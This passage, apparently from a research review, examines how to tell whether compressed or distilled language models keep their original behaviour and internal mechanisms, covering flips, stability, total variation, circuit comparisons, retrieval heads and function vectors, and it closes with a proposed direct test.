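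The differences in perplexity are also much smaller among compressed versions of one model. In the financial study, GPTQ and AWQ have perplexities of 7.49 and 7.62, a difference of 0.006 bits per character at four characters per token. If benchmark scores improve by 20 points for each reduction of 0.1 bits per character, the trend would predict a lead of about 1.2 points for GPTQ, well below the typical deviation of 3.1. AWQ could easily score higher even if the trend held for compressed models.

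Compression methods often use prediction loss, or something close to it, to decide what to remove, which makes that loss less informative as a measure of the compressed model. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Streamlining Redundant Layers to Compress Large Language Models*, found that when layers were chosen for removal by their effect on perplexity, the choice depended on the text sample. The pruned model could then have low perplexity on the sample used for pruning and still perform poorly on other data. The same objection applies to Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro's switches.

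### Equal accuracy, different answers

Accuracy can hide changes too, because a compressed model may lose some correct answers and gain others. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, count both kinds of change as flips:

flips = (right answers that became wrong + wrong answers that became right) / all questions.

Across six quantization schemes and seven tasks, accuracy changed by no more than 2 per cent, but as many as 13.6 per cent of answers flipped. Removing layers or pruning weights also increased flips steadily, while accuracy barely changed.

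Compression damage corrects nearly as many answers as it spoils because models are usually less certain when they are wrong. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model's first choice led its second by an average of 0.72 in probability when it was right and 0.49 when it was wrong. A small disturbance therefore changes wrong answers more often. One 4-bit method changed 5.0 per cent of the 70-billion-parameter model's right answers and 13.2 per cent of its wrong ones.

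Suppose the model had originally answered 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. It would lose 30 right answers and change 53 wrong ones. If a third of those 53 changed to the correct option, it would gain about 18 right answers, and accuracy would fall by only 1.2 points even though 48 answers had switched between right and wrong. The actual gains and losses are closer still, because wrong answers that change tend to move to the correct option more often than chance would predict.

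After Chen and colleagues removed layers from Llama 2 7B, its accuracy on a reading test with 3,498 questions rose from 35.5 to 36.9 per cent. The model gained 353 correct answers and lost 305, so 658 results changed. They propose a measure called stability, the share of questions that the model gets right both before and after pruning or wrong both before and after, with more weight on questions where the original model was confident. Each question's weight is exp(s), where s is the spread of the model's perplexities across the answer options. On this test the average spread is only about 0.001, so the weights are nearly equal and stability is close to the unweighted share, 81 per cent.

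Both measures ignore a change from one wrong answer to another. Comparing the models' full output probabilities avoids this. Dutta and colleagues recommend Kullback–Leibler divergence, but Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, found a measure that is easier to interpret. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities:

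TV = ½ · Σ |p(v) − q(v)|, over all tokens v.

If the original model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10 and the compressed one gives them 0.42, 0.48 and 0.10, total variation is 0.08 and the top-ranked token has changed. In 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models, the share of positions where the top token changed was close to the average total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05. Felicio also compared pairs of compressed models whose results came from different original models or texts. In 11 per cent of pairs, the model that changed more top tokens had the lower Kullback–Leibler divergence. It had the lower total variation in 1 per cent.

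These measures show how closely a compressed model imitates the original, not how capable it is. A model that corrected some of the original's mistakes would look less faithful than one that repeated them all. Fidelity is usually what matters for quantization, which aims to produce a smaller model that behaves identically. Fidelity to the starting model is a less natural goal when distillation is used to train a weak model to learn from a stronger one.

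Flips and stability are also uninformative when both models fail most of the time. The model from which Sabry and Belz's students took their layers has a composite of 5.3, and the best Budgeted LoRA student has 5.6. Even if the two shared no correct answers, at most 10.9 per cent of their results would differ on average, so the student would appear at least 89 per cent consistent with the original.

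## Comparing the internal mechanisms of original and compressed models

Flips, stability and total variation compare the outputs of two models, but models can give the same answers and compute them differently. Sabry and Belz make a claim about the computation when they explain their scores by saying that Budgeted LoRA preserves computational structure. To support such a claim for a few-shot task, researchers would have to show that some of the compressed model's attention heads still supply information about the task, that its later layers still use this information, and that the model needs both to answer an ordinary prompt. An attention pattern that resembles the original model's shows that a mechanism is visible, but not that the compressed model relies on it.

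### What distillation did to a counting circuit

In *Distilled Circuits*, Haskins and Adams (2025) compared GPT-2, which has 12 layers and 124 million weights, with its distilled student DistilGPT2, which has 6 layers and 82 million. The main task was to continue a number sequence spread over sentences such as "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2." They measured how far the model's raw score for the correct next number exceeded its score for the last number in the prompt. The difference averaged 6.12 in GPT-2, which makes the correct number about 450 times as likely as the incorrect one, and 3.75 in DistilGPT2, which makes it about 43 times as likely.

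They then looked for each model's circuit, the set of heads and feed-forward layers that do the task together. They replaced the output of one component at a time with its average on prompts with scrambled numbers, and kept the components whose replacement cut the lead by at least 20 per cent. Each model kept about 80 per cent of its lead when only its circuit worked normally, and the lead fell slightly below zero when only the circuit was disabled. They also paired heads that attend to the same things in both models. The table gives the change in the lead when each head is replaced.

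| Function of the head | GPT-2 | Change | DistilGPT2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects repeated elements | layer 1, head 5 | −28% | none found | – |
| Detects numbers | layer 4, head 4 | −33% | layer 2, head 4 | −88% |
| Moves numbers to the last token | layer 7, head 11 | −42% | layer 3, head 11 | −73% |
| Finds the next number | layer 9, head 1 | −35% | layer 4, head 1 | −78% |

Haskins and Adams conclude that the student relies more heavily on fewer components because it has fewer spare heads. The percentages exaggerate this somewhat, because the student starts with a smaller lead. Replacing the head that moves numbers lowers the raw score by nearly the same amount in both models, about 2.5 in GPT-2 and 2.7 in DistilGPT2. Replacing the head that detects numbers lowers it by 2.0 in GPT-2 and 3.3 in DistilGPT2, so the student does depend more on that head.

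Each of the three matched heads has the same number within its layer in both models. With twelve heads per layer, the probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 1,728. DistilGPT2 therefore probably started from copies of GPT-2's layers 4, 7 and 9, and these heads kept their function through training. The missing head may have been in a layer that was not copied to DistilGPT2.

The feed-forward layers are better evidence that training reorganised the computation. Layers 9 and 10 of GPT-2 both help compute the next number, and layer 4 of the student resembles both, with similarities of 0.63 and 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the student's layer had stayed a copy of layer 9, it should resemble layer 9 far more closely than layer 10. Haskins and Adams infer that the student merged the two layers.

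Sabry and Belz's student models also began as six layers of a twelve-layer model. Comparing such a student only with its teacher would mix up the effects of removing layers with those of training, so researchers would also need to examine the six-layer model before distillation.

DistilBERT and Minitron 4B also depend more on single components than their teachers, BERT and Llama 3.1 8B. Replacing a component harmed DistilBERT on average 2.7 times as much as BERT, and Minitron 4B 2.6 times as much as Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 4.0 times for the GPT-2 pair. Some of the increase in the GPT-2 pair arises because DistilGPT2 has half as many components as GPT-2, so the average effect would double if the total effect stayed the same.

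To compare models without inspecting heads by hand, Haskins and Adams propose an alignment score. They match each teacher component c with the most similar student component c′ and calculate

A = (1/|M|) · Σ S(c, c′) · (1 − |I(c) − I(c′)|),

where M is the set of matched pairs, S is the similarity of their activations and I is a component's effect on the task, scaled so that the largest effect in each model is 1. GPT-2 and DistilGPT2 score 0.95, and BERT and DistilBERT 0.89, even though the difference in performance is smaller within the BERT pair. This supports their view that a small performance gap does not establish similar computation.

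The score is hard to interpret, however. GPT-2 and DistilBERT reach 0.77 even though they are not teacher and student. One reason could be that the formula gives full credit for components that do nothing in either model. GPT-2 has 144 heads and 12 feed-forward layers. If 150 of these 156 components had no effect and matched perfectly, while the six that performed the task had no counterpart in the student, the score would be 150/156, or 0.96. The score can therefore be high even when the student has lost the whole circuit, so for few-shot tasks it would be safer to compare only the heads with large effects.

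### Training a student to match chosen heads

Ordinary distillation trains the student only to match the teacher's outputs. In *Circuit Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025) also trained the student to match the teacher's attention heads. The teacher was a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, and the students had 1 billion and 3 billion. In the first task, the model is given the locations of several objects and must complete a sentence such as "Box C contains the". In the second, it is given a short story and must identify where a character believes an object is after someone else has moved it.

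They first had to decide which student head corresponds to which teacher head. They remove each relevant head in turn and pair heads whose removal has a similar effect. But they measure both effects from the student's original accuracy, which then cancels out of the comparison:

d = |(P(s) − P(s without h)) − (P(s) − P(t without h′))| = |P(t without h′) − P(s without h)|.

The method pairs heads whose removal leaves the teacher and student with similar accuracy. If the teacher scores 85 per cent and the student 68, a student head whose removal lowers accuracy by 2 points would match a teacher head whose removal lowers it by 19, because both models would then score 66 per cent. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that the pairing is a heuristic.

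Their extra loss uses centred kernel alignment, or CKA. For each of the two heads being compared, they calculate how similar its outputs are for every pair of inputs, then compare the two resulting tables. CKA is 1 when the tables have the same pattern, and it works even when the two heads' outputs have different lengths.

On the box task, the 3-billion-parameter student started at 72 per cent accuracy. Training only the chosen heads, about 11 per cent of the total, raised this to 77 per cent with the ordinary loss and 82 per cent with the added CKA loss, close to the teacher's 85. Pairing the heads at random reduced accuracy to 63 per cent. The gains were smaller on the story task. The student rose from 58 per cent to 62 with the ordinary loss and 65 with matched heads, while the teacher scored 76.

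Higher accuracy could come from a different mechanism, so Wadhwa and colleagues also compared heads in the 1-billion-parameter students on new box prompts.

| | Before training | Ordinary loss | With head matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68% | 73% | 77% |
| CKA with matched teacher heads | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Attention to the correct object | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Rank correlation of head effects | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.55 |

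The rise in CKA is weak evidence because the training rewarded it directly. The last row is stronger evidence because it compares how much each student head and its matched teacher head contribute to the answer when researchers patch their outputs, which the training did not reward. The middle column matters most for ordinary distillation, where the student gained 5 points of accuracy while its heads became only slightly more like the teacher's. A student can evidently improve on a task without adopting much of the teacher's method.

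### Keeping the heads that retrieval needs

Another approach keeps the important attention heads and compresses the rest of the model. In *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2026) replaced most attention heads with recurrent units, which need less computation because they carry a fixed-size summary of the text so far instead of looking back at every token. These units are poor at finding a particular earlier item, so the researchers removed each head of the original model in turn, measured how much accuracy fell at looking up a value by its key, and kept the heads whose removal caused the largest drops.

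The table shows results for Llama 3.2 1B, which has 512 heads. The group scores are averages relative to the original model, which scores 100.

| Heads kept | Knowledge tasks | Retrieval-heavy tasks | Extracting facts from web pages | Key–value lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101.4 | 49.2 | 27.7% | 13.2% |
| 10 | 101.3 | 95.0 | 71.1% | 99.0% |
| 20 | 101.9 | 95.8 | 72.5% | 99.3% |
| Original model | 100.0 | 100.0 | 78.6% | 99.3% |

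The model without attention heads would appear to have lost nothing if it were tested only on knowledge tasks. Ten heads, or 2 per cent, restore most of the retrieval score. The retrieval group includes the lookup test used to select the heads, which makes the improvement look larger. Without that test, the score rises from 66 to 93. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, ten of 336 heads similarly raise the retrieval score from 52.1 to 96.4.

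A head with copied weights may not do the same job as before, because the layers that supply its input have changed. Bick and colleagues therefore repeated the ablations on a finished model with 20 original heads. Removing a single head pushed lookup accuracy below 70 per cent for 11 of the 20 heads, while removing a single recurrent unit did so for only 5 of the 492 units. Most of the retrieval therefore still happens in the heads they kept. Perplexity also improved most when the first 10 to 20 heads were restored, so it did reflect the loss of retrieval.

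Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection*, found the same contrast between abilities when they varied the number of full-attention layers. Commonsense scores came close to the original model's with only one such layer, while retrieval from long texts kept improving as they added more. To choose the layers, they restored one attention layer at a time and measured how much closer the student's output probabilities came to the teacher's. This worked better than ranking layers by a lookup task, although it involves no retrieval test, so a general measure of output similarity can help locate the parts that a specific ability needs.

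Retrieval heads are not necessarily function-vector heads, and neither study tested for function vectors. But the same design would suit Budgeted LoRA, whose controller allocates the dense budget regardless of what each head does. Researchers could keep the original matrices of the function-vector heads in one student and those of the same number of random heads in another, then compare the two.

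### Attention can change without better use of examples

Comparing a compressed model's attention under correct and incorrect demonstrations would be a convenient check because it requires no patching. In *Attention Sensitivity Is Not Enough*, He and Hu (2026) tested how far such a measure can be trusted in a model after further training. For each head in the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, they calculated the distance between the last token's attention in a prompt with correct labels and its attention in the same prompt with mixed-up labels. The distance reaches its maximum, √2 (about 1.414), only if the head puts all its attention on one token in the first prompt and on a different token in the second.

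The researchers fine-tuned one copy of the model with an extra reward for increasing this distance, and another copy without it. To measure whether the models used the demonstrations, they tested them on 480 small two-class classification tasks with arbitrary labels. The labels were correct in the matched condition and swapped in the mismatched condition.

| Model | Attention distance | Accuracy, matched | Accuracy, mismatched | Gap |
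|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.516 | 0.669 | 0.363 | 0.306 |
| Fine-tuned normally | 0.500 | 0.623 | 0.435 | 0.188 |
| Fine-tuned for attention distance | 1.413 | 0.692 | 0.340 | 0.352 |

Without demonstrations, the original model scored 0.492, about chance. With swapped labels, it scored well below that, as expected if it was following the rule in the prompt. The gap of 0.306 is therefore good evidence that the model used the pairing of inputs and labels.

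He and Hu emphasise a different result, from a harder question-answering test. The model trained for attention distance had a gap of −0.010 there, so its nearly threefold rise in attention distance brought no benefit. But the other fine-tuned models also had gaps close to zero, between 0.005 and 0.035, so the test had little chance of detecting a difference. On the classification tasks, the same model had the largest gap. Its increase over the original, from 0.306 to 0.352, is well within the margin of error. The evidence therefore shows that a large change in attention had little effect on behaviour, and does not show that the model stopped using demonstrations.

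The normally fine-tuned model is more relevant to compression. Its attention distance barely changed, but its gap fell by more than a third. The 95 per cent intervals overlap slightly (0.231 to 0.379 for the original and 0.115 to 0.260 for the fine-tuned model), and the researchers trained most versions only once. Still, a compressed model, like this fine-tuned one, could plausibly pass the attention check while using its examples less.

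The attention distance also does not measure which tokens a head attends to. In the original model, the most-attended token was a label 58 per cent of the time. After training for distance, this fell to 26 per cent, and much of the attention went to punctuation and other words in the demonstrations.

### Function vectors in models that have been compressed

In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) extracted function vectors from the 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models, which Meta made partly by pruning and distilling larger models. They used 50 tasks from Todd and colleagues' collection and the 20 attention heads with the largest effects. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, before they added any vector.

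| Base model | Ten demonstrations | Answers shuffled | No demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 65.6 | 13.0 | 17.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 75.3 | 15.4 | 15.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.1 | 19.9 | 12.8 |

Vectors from demonstrations raised the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on shuffled prompts. Vectors from written instructions also worked in that model, but helped less in the smaller model. Patching one of the 20 selected heads in the 3-billion-parameter model raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 1.39 percentage points, compared with 1.36 points in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Pruning and distillation can therefore produce a model whose function-vector heads have sizeable effects.

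This does not establish that the compression preserved them. The smaller models could have inherited their function-vector heads or formed new ones in the long training that followed the pruning. Davidson and colleagues were comparing instructions with demonstrations, not models before and after compression, and had no 3-billion-parameter model trained without pruning or distillation as a control. The 8-billion-parameter model differs from the smaller ones in width, depth, number of heads and training. The researchers also did not test whether a vector from the larger model works in the smaller ones.

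No study appears to have extracted function vectors from the same model before and after compression. Separate searches of preprints on quantized, distilled and pruned models found none, although they would have missed work not posted as preprints.

The closest experiments concern quantization and vectors other than function vectors. *Steering Under Compression* (2026) extracted steering vectors, which push a model towards some behaviour, from pairs of contrasting prompts at several levels of precision. Quantization left the directions of these vectors largely intact. The 8-bit vectors had cosine similarities of 0.989 to 0.998 with the 16-bit ones. For the 4-bit vectors, the range was 0.945 to 0.990, or angles of 8 to 19 degrees.

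A small change in direction does not necessarily affect how well an intervention works. *One Vector or Many?* (2026) tests interventions that make a model's text less toxic. Refitting the intervention on a 4-bit quantized model changed its average push two to four times as much as refitting it at full precision. Yet a selective version removed 88 to 92 per cent of the toxicity whether the researchers refitted it or carried it over unchanged.

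Cruder internal measures can miss a real loss of accuracy. In *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, Singh and Sajjad (2025) found no drastic changes in the individual neurons of several quantized models, though they did not examine attention heads. Quantizing Llama 2 7B to 4 bits made it 14 per cent less accurate at detecting toxic comments, but the share of inactive neurons in its first layer stayed at 0.05 per cent.

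Function vectors have been more useful for studying what fine-tuning does to a model. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained chat models on one task after another. After training on a series of classification tasks, Llama 2 7B scored 4.5 points lower on general tasks without demonstrations and 19.6 points lower with five demonstrations. They conclude that the model mostly still has the older functions but activates the wrong ones, and report that limiting changes to the function vectors during training reduced the drop in performance. Compression could have the same effect, and few-shot accuracy alone would not show whether a compressed model has lost a function or just fails to activate it.

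### A direct test

A direct test would compare a model with a compressed version of it on tasks where both perform clearly above chance. For a distilled student, the comparison should include both the teacher and the model that supplied the student's initial weights. Researchers would extract function vectors from each model separately, using the same prompts and the method of Todd and colleagues. They should also extract them from the original twice, with different prompts, to measure how much the results vary without compression. If two extractions from the original share only eight of their top ten heads, a compressed model that shares seven with the original has changed very little.

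The next step is to compare the heads' effects. Quantization and unstructured pruning leave every head in the same place, so the researchers can correlate the effects head by head. For a student with fewer layers, they could instead compare the size of the strongest effects and the number of heads needed to get most of the vector's benefit. They would also remove the selected heads on ordinary ten-shot prompts, with random heads removed as a control, to test whether each model still depends on them.

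They would then add each model's vector to that model's own activations on prompts without demonstrations. The best layer and strength may differ between models, so each needs its own search on separate data. In a study of traits that students pick up from teachers, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), one test took the teacher's vector from layer 23 of a Qwen model and the student's from layer 10. The useful result is the share of the few-shot benefit that the vector recovers:

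R = (accuracy with the vector − zero-shot accuracy) / (ten-shot accuracy − zero-shot accuracy).

Suppose the original scores 5 per cent without demonstrations, 80 with ten and 50 with the vector. R is 45/75, or 60 per cent. If the compressed model scores 5, 45 and 29, its R is also 60 per cent, even though it has lost nearly half of the original's few-shot accuracy. The vector still recovers the same share of the gain from demonstrations, but we can't tell from R whether the loss comes from a weaker vector or from later layers that use it less well.

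Adding the original model's function vector to the compressed model would help separate these causes. Zhou and colleagues did something similar for facts by copying activations into a quantized model.

| Original's vector in the compressed model | Compressed model's own vector | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | The heads supply the information and later layers use it |
| Works | Fails | The heads no longer supply it properly |
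| Fails | Works | The mechanism works but represents the task differently |
| Fails | Fails | Later layers are damaged, or one vector cannot convey the task |

If the two models have different widths, the original's vector does not fit into the compressed model. The researchers could run both models on the same ordinary text and fit a matrix W and an offset b that turn the original's activations into the compressed model's:

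minimise Σ ‖W·h(original) + b − h(compressed)‖².

The translated vector is then W·v. The offset drops out because a function vector is added to an activation and isn't a whole activation itself. Vectors for the wrong task, translated the same way, would serve as a control. A direct transfer can fail even between models of equal width. When Davidson and colleagues took instruction vectors from the chat versions of Llama 3.2 and added them to the base versions, the vectors had little or slightly negative effect, although such transfers worked well in three other base models. CKA avoids translation by comparing which tasks have similar vectors within each model, but it doesn't test whether the vectors work.

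This test would be difficult to apply to Sabry and Belz's student models, because shuffling the labels does not lower the composite score of the model that supplied their layers. If the right answer is as likely with shuffled labels as with correct ones, patching has little to restore, and the measured effects will be close to zero even for heads that matter. At 5.6 per cent accuracy, it would also take about 1,800 attempts to collect the 100 correctly answered prompts the method needs per task.

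Researchers could replace the shuffled prompts with prompts that have no demonstrations or that demonstrate another task. Patching would then also identify heads that convey only the answer format, such as "give one letter", so the experiment would need a control with the right format and the wrong rule. A simpler first experiment would be to quantize or prune Llama 3.2 1B, because shuffling lowers its accuracy from 65.6 to 13.0 per cent, which gives the extraction a large effect to use.
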